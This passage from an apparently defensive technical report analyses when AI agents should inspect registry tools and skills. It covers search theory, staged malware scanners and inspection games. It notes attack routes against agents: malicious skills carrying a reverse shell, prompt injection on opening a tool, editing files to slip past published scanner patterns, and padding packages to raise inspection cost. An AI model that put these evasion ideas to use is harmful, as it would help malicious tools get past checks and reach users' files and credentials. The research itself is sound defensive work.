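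Those numbers don't usefully measure how models trade attention against reward, because the experiment never varied the reward and gave every model the whole text every time, so no model could choose to read less. On undistorted text, the fitted accuracy is e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)), so λ only restates how often a model is right. A proper test would raise the stakes and measure whether the model reads more.

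### Free information that replaces reading

Good's theorem applies to an agent that acts directly on free information. An agent that can still spend attention to learn more may read less when it is given a free description, and it may then make a worse final decision.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyzes people who get free advice from an AI system and then decide how much more to learn at their own expense. It separates the quality of the final decision from the payoff after learning costs. Under the entropy cost, free advice never lowers that payoff, but it can lower the quality of the decision, depending on how many states of the world matter.

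With two states it can't, whatever the actions and payoffs. This holds for the entropy cost and for any other cost equal to the expected drop in some measure of uncertainty. Advice can make one state seem more or less likely, but it can't divert the decision-maker's attention from one distinction to another, because there is only one to make.

Three possible states are enough for free information to make decisions worse. In their example, a patient has a 10% chance of a severe condition, a 30% chance of a mild one, and a 60% chance of one that makes treatment dangerous. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and λ is 1. Without advice, the doctor pays 0.244 for tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, for a net payoff of 0.120. Suppose a free signal then reveals whether the condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats. If it isn't, the chance that treatment would help falls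 to one in three, and the no-attention condition is met: ⅓e + ⅔e^(−3) is 0.94, which is below 1. The doctor then orders no tests and never treats the mild cases. The net payoff rises to 0.300, but the average value of the decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, or about 18%.

With more states, advice can also misdirect attention. Chen, Lin and Huang describe a triage problem with three serious categories and one routine one. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely leads the decision-maker to start considering it and to pay less attention to telling the serious ones apart. The loss in quality is small, about 0.6%.

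An agent that cares only whether a tool is malicious or benign faces two states. In that case, the theorem guarantees that an informative description does no harm only if the way learning is priced meets a condition that a flat price per file doesn't meet. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 converters, of which 30 are malicious (p = 0.3%), with B = $10 and L = $100. If a perfect inspection costs 27 cents, the agent inspects every converter, spends $2,700 and uses nothing malicious.

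Now suppose that the listings show which converters come from a verified domain. Of the 10,000 converters, 9,000 do, and 18 of those are malicious. The other 1,000 include the remaining 12. For a converter with a verified domain, p is 0.2%, which is below the 0.27% threshold, so the agent uses it unread:

| | Without the domain check | With the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Converters inspected | 10,000 | 1,000 |
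| Cost of inspection | $2,700 | $270 |
| Malicious converters used | 0 | 18 |
| Losses from attacks | $0 | $1,800 |
| Total cost | $2,700 | $2,070 |

The agent saves $630 overall but lets through 18 attacks that it would otherwise have stopped. The check is an improvement if the same person pays for the tokens and bears the losses. But if a company pays for the tokens and its users lose their files, the users would be better off if the agent had never seen the domain.

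A stronger signal would remove most of this harm. If only one of the 9,000 verified converters were malicious, the agent would still use them all unread, but attacks would cost $100 instead of $1,800. Chen, Lin and Huang prove a general version of this for their own class of costs. Wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that decisions first get worse and then get better. A listing does harm when it is informative enough that the agent stops reading, but not informative enough to replace what the agent would have learned by reading.

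They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions, again because people then check less for themselves. The structured fields that Wang and Zhang propose for registries could have this effect on agents, but their tests did not let the models read a tool's contents. Chen, Lin and Huang recommend that anyone evaluating advice record follow-up checks as well as final choices. A registry that changes its listings could do the same by counting how often agents open a tool's files before using it.

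## Which of several tools to open, and when to stop looking

A registry search often returns several tools for the same job, and the agent needs only one. The thresholds so far apply to one tool at a time, so they don't determine which candidate to open first or whether to keep looking after finding one that works.

### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a general version of this problem. A searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a reward of unknown size. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible reward is. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes. She pays for every box she opens but keeps only the best reward, and she cannot take an unopened box.

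A complete plan could be enormous. If each of ten tools can turn out in three ways, there are 59,049 possible sets of findings. Weitzman showed that Pandora needs only one number per box, its reservation value, which is the sure payoff at which opening the box just breaks even. If v is the unknown reward and c is the cost of opening the box, the reservation value z solves

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c

where E stands for the average over the possible rewards. The left side is the improvement Pandora can expect from the box if she already has z in hand. For a box that contains R with probability w and nothing otherwise, the solution is z = R − c/w.

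She should next open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each value depends only on its own box, so adding a tool to a registry would not change the values of the others. A tool's position in the list does not affect these values either, although it strongly influenced the models that Wang and Zhang tested.

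Suppose an agent finds three file converters, and a thorough inspection of each, including a trial run, costs $1. An inspection shows for certain whether a converter works and is safe. If it fails on either count, the agent won't use it, so it is worth nothing. All the figures are illustrative:

| Converter | Value if it works and is safe | Chance of that | Expected value minus inspection cost | Reservation value |
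|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $20 | 20% | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Standard | $10 | 80% | $7.00 | $8.75 |
| Basic | $6 | 95% | $4.70 | $4.95 |

The agent should open the fast converter first, even though it has the lowest expected value and will probably fail. If it works, the agent stops. If it fails, the agent opens the standard converter, and opens the basic one only if the standard one fails too.

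The fast converter is worth opening in any case. Even with the standard converter's $10 in hand, the agent would gladly pay $1 for a 20% chance of another $10. Opening the fast one first means that, one time in five, the agent never has to pay for inspecting the standard one. More obvious methods earn less:

| Method | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Weitzman's rule | $9.35 |
| Always open the tool with the largest immediate expected gain, until none has a positive one | $9.11 |
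| Open tools in order of expected value and use the first that works | $7.97 |

The loss from looking only one step ahead is small here, but *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) points to examples where it is arbitrarily large. The paper also places Weitzman's rule in a wider family of methods that compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a shortcut that Kleinberg and colleagues discovered in 2016 for calculating the $9.35. It caps each tool's value at its reservation value, ignores the inspection costs, and averages the highest capped value across the possible outcomes. For the three converters, this gives 20% × $15 + 64% × $8.75 + 15.2% × $4.95 = $9.35.

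The rule assumes the agent can keep searching. If it had the budget for only one inspection, it should open the standard converter, for an average gain of $7 instead of $3. Weitzman gives a similar example and warns that the rule doesn't determine which boxes to open when only a limited number can be opened.

### Why the possible loss drops out

The loss L from a malicious tool doesn't affect the order in which the agent should open tools, because a reservation value depends only on rewards above it and an agent with a perfect inspection never uses a malicious tool. The base rate p hardly matters either. If inspection costs 5 cents, a converter worth $10 with a 10% chance of being malicious has a reservation value of $9.94. A converter worth $9.90 with a 0.1% chance has a reservation value of $9.85, so the agent should open the riskier converter first.

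That conclusion depends on the inspection being perfect. The scanner that Yang and colleagues tested misses 23% of malicious tools. If L is $1,000, the riskier converter would still have a 2.5% chance of being malicious after passing that scan, and using it would lose about $16 on average, so the agent shouldn't bother to scan it.

Opening a tool also exposes the agent to prompt injection. Weitzman notes that his formula can include a chance that opening a box causes an accident that ends the search and wipes out every reward. A 1% chance of such an accident would lower the fast converter's reservation value from $15 to $14.23. If the accident also cost the agent $1,000, the expected cost of opening the converter would rise by $10, and it would no longer be worth opening.

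### Taking a tool unopened

An agent can use a tool without reading it, but in the Pandora's box problem, Pandora has to open a box before taking it. Doval (2017) removed that requirement in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. In Doval's example, a student can accept a place at a school without attending its visit day.

With one box and a known fallback, the searcher now needs a second number, the backup value b, which solves

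E[max(b − v, 0)] = c

The searcher should take the box unopened if the fallback is worth less than b, open it if the fallback is worth between b and z, and keep the fallback if it is worth more than z. If b is not below z, opening the box is never worthwhile. For a tool that is malicious with probability p and otherwise worth more than b, the backup value b is c/p − L. With a fallback of zero, the agent should therefore use the tool unread when p is below c/L, the single-tool model's lower threshold for a perfect inspection.

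When an agent has several tools to choose from, the option of using one without inspecting it can change which one to inspect first. Suppose an agent has two converters, and inspecting either costs $1. Both run on copies of the user's files, so cleaning up after a bad one costs only $2.

| Converter | Value if good | Chance that it is good | Expected value if used unread | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
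| Established | $10 | 80% | $7.60 | $8.75 |
| New | $12 | 25% | $1.50 | $8.00 |

Weitzman's rule would open the established converter first, but a different plan does better:

| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Open the new one; if it is bad, use the established one unread | $7.70 |
| Use the established one unread | $7.60 |
| Open the established one; if it is bad, open the new one | $7.40 |
| Open the new one; if it is bad, open the established one | $7.25 |

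The established converter is good enough to use without checking, so paying $1 to inspect it is a waste when the only alternative is having no converter. The new one is worth using only if an inspection shows it is good. Doval proves that the only reason to open a box other than the one with the highest reservation value is to keep the highest-value box unopened as a backup.

No other fixed ranking can replace Weitzman's, because the best order may depend on what the agent finds along the way. Suppose the agent has already opened a third converter. If it was worthless, the agent should still open the new converter next. If it was worth $5, the agent should open the established one next, for an average of $8.15 compared with $8.00 from starting with the new one. Having $5 in hand makes it more useful to discover that the established converter is bad, because the agent has something better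 to fall back on. Doval gives an example with three schools in which the best search order changes in this way.

### When the simple rule still works

Doval also shows that Weitzman's rule remains optimal whenever the best payoff in hand is at least as large as the backup value of every unopened box. An agent that can decline every tool always has a payoff of zero in hand, so if inspection is perfect, the condition holds when inspecting each candidate costs no more than the expected loss from using it without inspection (c ≤ pL).

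At the 0.16% base rate from the audit by Liu and colleagues, a 5-cent inspection meets this condition if L is at least $31.25. An agent choosing among tools that could empty an account can therefore use the simple rule. Complications arise when a tool can do little damage or is expensive to read. Inspecting the established converter, for example, costs $1 and avoids an expected loss of only 40 cents.

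Doval also provides a quick test for an agent that is about to use its favorite tool without reading it while others remain unopened. Stopping there can be optimal only if the favorite's expected value is at least as high as every other tool's reservation value. Its backup value must also be at least as high as the fallback and every other tool's expected value. The established converter fails the first condition because its expected value of $7.60 is below the new converter's reservation value of $8.00, so the agent should open something before settling for it. The test can only rule out stopping, since a tool can meet both conditions and still not be the right choice.

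### How hard the best plan is to find

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the searcher may take boxes unopened. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of boxes. The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It uses the numbers to set the boxes' costs and probabilities so that the best opening order reveals whether an equal division exists. The problem is hard even when each box has only three possible rewards (0, ½ and 1), but it is easy when every reward is either 0 or 1.

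The best plan nevertheless has a simple form, which *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) established at about the same time as Fu and colleagues. The searcher opens boxes in a set order, each with its own threshold. If a reward reaches its box's threshold, the searcher switches to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes and never takes one unopened. If none does, the searcher ends by taking one particular box, chosen at the start, without opening it. The hard part is finding the right initial order.

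Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, begin with two naive plans: follow Weitzman's rule as if opening were compulsory, or take the box with the highest expected value unopened. The better of the two always earns at least half of the best possible payoff. This is because any plan's payoff comes partly from boxes it opened and partly from boxes it took unopened. The first naive plan earns at least as much as the opened part, and the second at least as much as the unopened part.

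Under a committing policy, the agent picks at most one tool that it will never open, treats that tool's expected value as a sure payoff, and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. With 20 tools, there are only 21 such policies to compare. In the example with two converters, the best policy keeps the established converter as the unopened fallback and earns the full $7.70.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always earns at least 63% of the optimum, or 80% with two boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai extended the 80% guarantee to any number of boxes. Guha and colleagues had proved the same result in 2008 for rewards with finitely many possible values, but their paper was about wireless channels and few people working on search knew of it. Beyhaghi and Cai also found methods that get as close to the optimum as desired, as did Fu and colleagues, although computing time rises steeply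 as the permitted error shrinks.

*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) offers a simpler method for a searcher who must choose an item and wants to minimize the total cost. For each item, the searcher randomly commits either to never opening it or to never taking it unopened, with a probability calculated from that item alone. The searcher then follows Weitzman's rule, and the expected cost is at most a third above the minimum.

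The percentages may not carry over exactly to malicious tools, because the approximation results for payoffs assume that rewards are never negative. The argument for one half still works if the agent can decline every tool. An agent with five candidates can compare the six committing policies. The value of p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, and the agent's uncertainty about it is likely to cause larger errors than its choice of method.

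### Tools that share a publisher

All of these results assume that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. This is often false for tools, since one actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Suppose that 0.5% of publishers are malicious and that half of the tools they publish are. An unopened tool then has a 0.25% chance of being malicious. If the agent finds one of a publisher's tools to be malicious, the chance for each of that publisher's other tools rises to 50%. If it finds the tool to be clean, the chance for the others falls only to about 0.13%.

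Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favor boxes whose contents are highly correlated with those of others, because opening one also gives information about the others. An agent might therefore start with a publisher's shortest tool, even if it would rather use a longer one. But Weitzman saw no easy way to turn this into a general rule, and later work supports his doubts. Beyhaghi and Cai's survey describes a result by Chawla and colleagues for searchers who want to minimize costs and must learn the correlations from past samples. Approximating the best flexible plan can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of boxes. Plans that fix the opening order are much easier to approximate, and a generalized version of Weitzman's rule comes within a constant factor of the best of them.

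A practical compromise is to update the probabilities after each inspection and recalculate the reservation values. Scully and Terenin describe this approach for finding the best settings of a system that is expensive to test, where similar settings give similar results. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, it matched or beat most of the alternatives. It uses what earlier inspections revealed about the remaining options, but when valuing an inspection, it ignores what that inspection might reveal about other options. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a reservation-value rule can remain optimal for many ways of learning during the search.

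The model also treats the boxes as fixed, but publishers can change their tools in response to how agents search. The survey cites work by Armstrong on why a seller might profit from making its product harder to inspect. An attacker could have a similar reason to pad a package with harmless files. If p is 0.16% and L is $100, using a tool unread has an expected loss of 16 cents. An agent with no better fallback than declining should read the tool first if inspection costs 5 cents, but use it unread if padding raises that cost to 20 cents.

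## What inspection costs in computation, and how staged checks reduce it

The inspection price of 5 cents in many of the converter examples is close to the fee for having a strong model read an ordinary skill in late 2026. A small model costs about an eightieth as much. For most skills the fee is therefore a minor part of c, and waiting, crowded context and human review of alarms can each add more.

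### The model's fee

Most skills are short. *SkillsBench* (2026) measured 767,425 of them and found a median of about 1,200 tokens for SKILL.md and 1,800 for the whole package. About 60% of packages contained only SKILL.md. Skills for software engineering are slightly longer. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that their SKILL.md files averaged 2,078 tokens, and 95% had no more than 5,565. A few skills are much longer, and the longest instruction file in *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (2026) had 116,239 tokens.

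Model providers charge separately for tokens a model reads and tokens it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* prices GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for that model. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs (2026). If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict (an illustrative figure), one reading costs:

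| Skill | Tokens read | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction file (lower quartile) | 600 | 0.06 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Median package | 1,800 | 0.07 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Longest instruction file | 116,239 | 1.2 cents | 97 cents |

Astra costs 5.4 cents for the median package, and 4 of those cents pay for writing, so the amount of reasoning affects the cost more than the length of the skill does. For very long packages, length matters more. The largest package in *SkillsBench* took up more than 1.6 gigabytes, and would cost about $3,200 for Astra to read if it were all text.

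These prices change quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its top Fable model by a fifth with version 5.2, while Google set the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double on December 1, as Willison noted. An agent therefore needs current prices to compare c with the value of an inspection.

A trial run also needs a computing environment. OpenAI rents a container with 1 GB of memory for 3 cents per 20-minute session and bills eligible sessions by the minute, with a five-minute minimum. The three to five one-minute runs that Liu and colleagues gave each suspicious skill would together fit within that minimum and cost 0.75 cents in total, excluding the cost of using a model to analyze the logs.

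### Waiting, context and alarms

Providers charge more for faster responses and less for slower ones. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if the customer can wait two hours, or 40% for eight hours. A registry that screens skills when publishers upload them can take the discount, but an agent in the middle of a task usually can't. If a person is waiting for the agent and their time is worth $60 an hour, each second costs 1.7 cents, so a delay of just over three seconds costs as much as having Astra read the median package.

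An agent that reads a file into its own context window pays for it again at every later step, though at a lower rate for text the provider has cached. At Astra's cached rate of $0.40 per million tokens, carrying the median package through 50 more steps adds 3.6 cents. Carrying the 116,239-token file adds $2.32, more than twice the cost of first reading it. An agent has to carry the instruction file of any skill it uses, so the extra cost of inspection comes from scripts, reference files, and any skills it reads but decides not to use. A separate reader avoids most of this cost because only its verdict enters the agent's context.

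Human review is often the largest cost. If a share a of tools set off an alarm and each alarm costs r to review, review adds a × r to the average cost of inspecting a tool. Suppose ten minutes of a specialist's time costs $10 per alarm. At the 0.16% base rate, Yang and colleagues' scanner would flag 1.25% of tools, so review would cost 12.5 cents per tool, more than twice Astra's fee for reading the median package. Two rival scanners in the same tests wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of benign skills. Reviewing their false alarms would cost about $1.74 and $5.03 per tool.

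An agent can avoid that expense by declining whatever the scanner flags. The false alarms then count as lost benefit in the gain formula, so adding a review expense for them would be double counting. Declining is the better choice for a single converter worth $10. A flagged converter still has a 90% chance of being benign, so a perfect review would recover about $9 on average and cost $10. The calculation differs for a registry because one review can serve everyone who might download the skill.

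### Filtering before judging

SkillGate, the scanner by Yang and colleagues, shows how to avoid having a model read everything. It intercepts a skill before the agent loads it, joins all the Markdown files in the package into one text, and passes that text through three stages:

- **Pattern filter.** SkillGate searches for 530 patterns, most of them derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Examples are a command that decodes hidden text and runs it, and a reference to the file where Amazon's cloud credentials are kept. A skill with no match counts as safe, and no model reads it.
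- **Snippets.** For each match, SkillGate cuts out the matching text with 500 characters on either side. It drops near-duplicates, keeps up to 20 snippets and limits their total length to 8,000 characters.
- **Model judge.** A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the snippets and calls the skill safe, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence score. By default, SkillGate blocks a skill that the judge calls malicious with at least 70% confidence.

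In a test on 1,650 skill files, of which 150 (9.1%) were malicious, SkillGate had a detection rate of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1.13%. It sent the judge 77% fewer input tokens than full reading would have. The filter cleared 67% of the files in about 139 milliseconds each, while files that went on to the judge took about 2,208 milliseconds each.

| Method | Malicious files flagged (of 150) | Benign files flagged (of 1,500) | Model calls |
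|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 135 | 406 | 0 |
| Judge reads every file | 121 | 26 | 1,650 |
| Filter, then judge reads snippets | 115 | 17 | 540 |

In a series of checks like this one, a tool is flagged only if every stage flags it. The detection rates therefore multiply, and so do the false-alarm rates. The filter caught 90% of malicious files and the judge confirmed about 85% of those, which gives 77%. The filter flagged 27.1% of benign files and the judge upheld about 4% of those flags, which gives 1.13%. The price is

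c = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the filter, c₂ the cost of the judge and s the share of files the filter sends on. In a registry with 0.16% malicious skills, s would fall from 33% to about 27%, because fewer files would contain real attacks, and the average delay would fall from 818 milliseconds to about 700.

Staging saves little money on tokens. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens per verdict, the saving is about 3.8 cents per file at Astra's prices and 0.05 cents at Luna's. Differences in errors can be worth far more. When the judge read every file, it caught 3.5 percentage points more attacks and raised 0.63 points more false alarms. At the 0.16% base rate, with B at $10 and L at $5,000, the extra catches are worth 28 cents per tool and the extra false alarms cost 6 cents. At Luna's prices, full reading becomes the better choice once L exceeds roughly $1,100. That threshold is rough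 because results varied between runs. SkillGate, for example, raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in its three runs.

Lowering SkillGate's confidence threshold could improve its results more than having it read more text. If it accepted the judge's verdicts at 14% confidence instead of 70%, it would catch 82.4% of the malicious files with 1.33% false alarms, better than full reading on both counts. But Yang and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test results, so it might not work as well on new files.

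The test assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Yang and colleagues have published SkillGate's patterns, so a real attacker could edit a file until it matched none of them, and then no model would read it. The 150 malicious files were also handmade examples rather than skills from real attackers. SkillGate joins only Markdown files, so it would not have read calculate.py, which contained the calculator skill's reverse shell.

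### Other ways to shorten the reading

A small model's attention, rather than a fixed list of patterns, can determine what a judge reads. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) had a very small model read each skill in full and recorded which passages drew most of its attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the text influences the model's processing. They reasoned that a malicious instruction has to attract a model's attention to work. They then passed the five highest-ranked passages to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

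A staged scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost an estimated $34 in judge fees, compared with $76 for having the same judge read every skill in full. Two people then reviewed 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious. The staged method had found 109 of these, and full reading had found 81. The difference was greatest for skills that posed as harmless, where the staged method found 68 of 82 and full reading found 37. A payload in the middle of long, ordinary documentation seems easier to recognize when the judge sees it without the documentation.

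That result suggests that full reading may not always be the most accurate option. But the 109 out of 131 is not a detection rate, because the reviewers never saw malicious skills that neither method flagged. In a laboratory test with known attacks, the staged method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills, and the judge caught 10 when it scored every passage. Neither raised a false alarm on 120 benign skills, though by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

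The review must have cost far more than the scan. If each reviewer spent ten minutes per skill at $60 an hour, reviewing the 359 flags would have taken about 120 hours and cost $7,180. After the review, 121 of the cases were still in dispute.

Huang and colleagues cut costs by training a small model for the task instead of shortening the text. It reads up to 8,192 tokens of each SKILL.md and scores 1,000 skills in about 4.5 minutes on part of one graphics processor, without provider fees. General-purpose models cost between $0.80 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills in the same tests. If each alarm led to a $10 review, however, the trained model's 3.3% false-alarm rate would cost about 33 cents per benign skill, and its 36% rate on skills from unfamiliar sources would cost $3.60. Both amounts exceed the saving on model fees, which is less than one cent per skill.

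These two systems concentrate on text, while *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines whole packages, including scripts and settings. Fixed rules extract sensitive behavior, such as opening a network connection. A small model then predicts from SKILL.md what the skill should need and checks whether the extracted behavior fits. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.81 on real malicious skills and 0.91 and 0.97 on two other test sets. The gain formula can't use these scores because d and f can't be recovered from F1 alone. Each skill took 19 to 28 seconds, which costs 32 to 48 cents if a person is waiting at $60 an hour.

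| Screener | What the final judge reads | Attacks caught | False alarms | Time or fee per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Text around matched patterns | 76.9% | 1.13% | 0.8 seconds |
| Etteib and colleagues | Five passages | 52% | 0 of 120 | 0.025 cents |
| Huang and colleagues | SKILL.md | 95.6% | 3.3% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ou and colleagues | Summary of behavior in the whole package | F1 of 0.81 to 0.97 | Included in F1 | 19 to 28 seconds |

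Each row comes from a different set of skills, so the table can't rank the screeners by accuracy.

### When to pay for the stronger check

A staged system needs a rule for acting on the quick check's result. SkillGate uses one cutoff, and any skill without a match passes. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule generally has two cutoffs. The paper studies answers from language models, where a quick check gives each answer a score and a slower one, such as inspection by a person, settles whether the answer is correct. If the quick check's scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy accepts answers above the higher cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the slower check for those in between.

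For tools, let x be the probability that a tool is malicious after the cheap check, and suppose that the strong check is perfect and costs c. Compared with an agent that already knows the truth, each choice has an expected cost. Using the tool costs xL, declining it costs (1 − x)B, and checking costs c. The agent should take the cheapest, so its average cost per tool is

E[min(c, xL, (1 − x)B)]

The agent uses the tool if x is below c/L, declines it if x is above 1 − c/B, and runs the check otherwise. The thresholds are the same as for a single perfect inspection, but they now apply to x instead of p.

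Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1, B is $10, L is $1,000 and p is 0.16%. The thresholds are then 0.1% and 90%, and p lies between them, so without a cheap check the agent should inspect every tool thoroughly. With SkillGate as the cheap check, a pass lowers the probability to 0.037%, so the agent uses the tool. A flag, which 1.25% of tools get, raises it to 9.8%, so the agent inspects the tool thoroughly. The average cost per tool falls from $1 to 38 cents, and nearly all of the 38 cents is expected loss from attacks that SkillGate misses.

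If L is $5,000, the lower threshold drops to 0.02%. A pass from SkillGate doesn't bring the probability that a tool is malicious below that threshold, so the agent should inspect every tool whatever SkillGate reports, and running SkillGate first saves nothing. SkillGate would have to catch about 88% of malicious tools to be useful at this value of L.

Kiyani and colleagues identify calibration as one of two properties that a low-compute check needs. A calibrated check's scores match the real frequencies, so one in ten tools with a score of 10% is malicious. A check can lose calibration when the base rate changes. On the test set, 87.5% of SkillGate's flags were correct, but at a base rate of 0.16% only 9.8% would be. If a thorough inspection cost $2, the upper threshold, above which an agent declines a tool without inspecting it, would be 80%. An agent that still believed the 87.5% figure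 would therefore decline every flagged tool, although about nine in ten would be harmless.

The second property is sharpness, which means that scores are often close to 0 or 1. A check that gave every tool a score of 0.16% would be perfectly calibrated in that registry but would never change a decision. Sharp scores save money because fewer tools fall in the middle range.

### Learning the thresholds with random checks

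An agent that doesn't know whether its quick check is calibrated can learn the thresholds as it goes. The algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues always runs the strong check on items in the middle range, and runs it on a small random share of the others. Without those random checks, it would never detect a bad item it had accepted, and could keep accepting similar ones indefinitely. When a random check finds a bad item in the accept range, the algorithm tightens the acceptance threshold. If it checks one accepted item in 20, it gives each bad item it finds 20 times the weight, to account for the ones it didn't check.

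With high probability, this keeps the share of bad items that the algorithm accepts below a chosen target, plus a margin that shrinks as more bad items arrive. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the cheap check or about where the items come from. But it is much less useful when bad items are rare. The largest part of the margin is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq))

where N is the number of bad items so far, q is the smallest probability of a random strong check, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With δ and q both at 5%, the margin is down to 10 percentage points only after about 17,500 bad items. At a base rate of 0.16%, an agent would have to screen 11 million tools to meet that many. After 10,000 tools, which would include about 16 malicious ones, the margin is above 100% and the guarantee says nothing.

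Bad items were common in the experiments. In one task, a model solved Sudoku puzzles by proposing one digit at a time. Running the strong check on every digit solved 44.2% of puzzles, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. On hard mathematics problems, the weak check's scores were less sharp, and the reduction in strong checks was smaller. The algorithm solved 60% of these problems with two strong checks per problem, while always running the strong check solved 63.5% with 2.8.

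Selective checking has also helped in software repair, a related task without an attacker. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. This happened at 3.43% of steps and added 9% to the cost, and the share of problems solved rose from 75.47% to 77.20%. When an untrained version of the small model chose among alternatives at every step, the agent solved 76.40% of problems at 2.26 times the cost of no checking.

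The gain of 1.73 points is modest, since results without checking varied by about 1.4 points between runs. A second agent gained a similar amount, from 72.60% to 74.27%, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Zou and colleagues somewhat understate the added cost because they counted the small model as free to run.

In a preliminary test, the timing of checks mattered more than their number. The share of problems solved was 75.0% with a check at every fifth step, slightly lower than with no checks, and 76.6% with checks only on the closing steps of each task, about 4% of all steps. An agent with a small budget for inspecting tools would probably do better to use it just before granting access to something valuable than to inspect every twentieth tool.

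### When the cheap check may be failing

A lightweight check can get worse without visible signs. A scanner's patterns may be out of date, or a testing service may share a fault with the tools it tests. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) modeled an agent that can't observe whether its lightweight check has degraded. The agent uses an imperfect warning signal and Bayes' rule to update b, the probability that the check has degraded. It can then choose no check, the lightweight check, an independent reviewer, or a more robust and resource-intensive check.

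In the main example, the cheap check costs 0.35, the robust check costs 1.5, an uncaught error costs 10, and degradation removes 80% of the cheap check's ability to catch errors. The agent should use the cheap check while b is below about 0.345 and the robust check above that, even if it isn't convinced that the cheap check has failed. At that threshold, the robust check is expected to catch about 36 percentage points more of the errors, which is enough to offset its extra cost. If every reliable check costs more than the errors it would prevent, the agent should drop a failing check without replacing it.

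The same reasoning applies to the agent that uses SkillGate to decide which tools need a $1 inspection. With L at $1,000, a pass justifies skipping that inspection only if SkillGate still catches at least 38% of malicious tools. If a degraded SkillGate would catch 15% instead of 77%, the agent should inspect every tool once it thinks degradation is more than about 63% likely. That threshold is much higher than 0.345 because the agent gives up more by switching when malicious tools are rare and thorough inspections are expensive.

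In Anand and Singh's simulation, an agent that responded to the warning signal let 13.7% of items through with errors, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks with the same total budget. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information or when the degraded check was still the best choice. Anand and Singh set the costs and error rates by hand and generated the data from the model they were testing, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real checks degrade. Their model also assumes that the agent's choice of check doesn't affect future errors, which would be wrong if attackers responded to that choice.

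A real agent would need its own way to notice that SkillGate had degraded. It could run strong checks on a random sample of the tools SkillGate had passed, but this could take thousands of inspections, because about one in 2,700 of those tools would be malicious if SkillGate were working normally and one in 730 if it were degraded. Running SkillGate on ten known malicious skills would be much quicker, since it should catch about eight of them when working normally and one or two when degraded. That test would detect a scanner that had stopped working, but it would miss a new technique that attackers had learned to use to evade the scanner.

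## How publishers respond to the chance of inspection

So far, this report has treated p, the probability that a tool is malicious, as fixed for a given registry. In fact, p depends on how many people choose to publish malicious tools, and they can take the chance of inspection into account. More people will try to steal if agents inspect nothing, because stealing is then easy. If agents inspect everything, most attacks fail, attackers give up, and the inspections stop finding anything. An agent that bases its inspection policy on p is therefore relying on a value that is partly the result of inspection policies.

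### The inspection game

Social scientists model this kind of conflict as a two-player inspection game. Here, a publisher releases either an honest tool or a malicious one, and an agent that wants to use the tool inspects it first with probability q, the inspection rate. A malicious publisher gains G if the tool goes undetected and loses K, the penalty, if an inspection flags it. Both are measured relative to honest publishing, which has a payoff of zero. The model leaves out false alarms for now.

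| | Honest tool | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses it unread | Agent: B; publisher: 0 | Agent: −L; publisher: G |
| Agent inspects it first | Agent: B − c; publisher: 0 | Agent: −(1 − d)L − c; publisher: (1 − d)G − dK |

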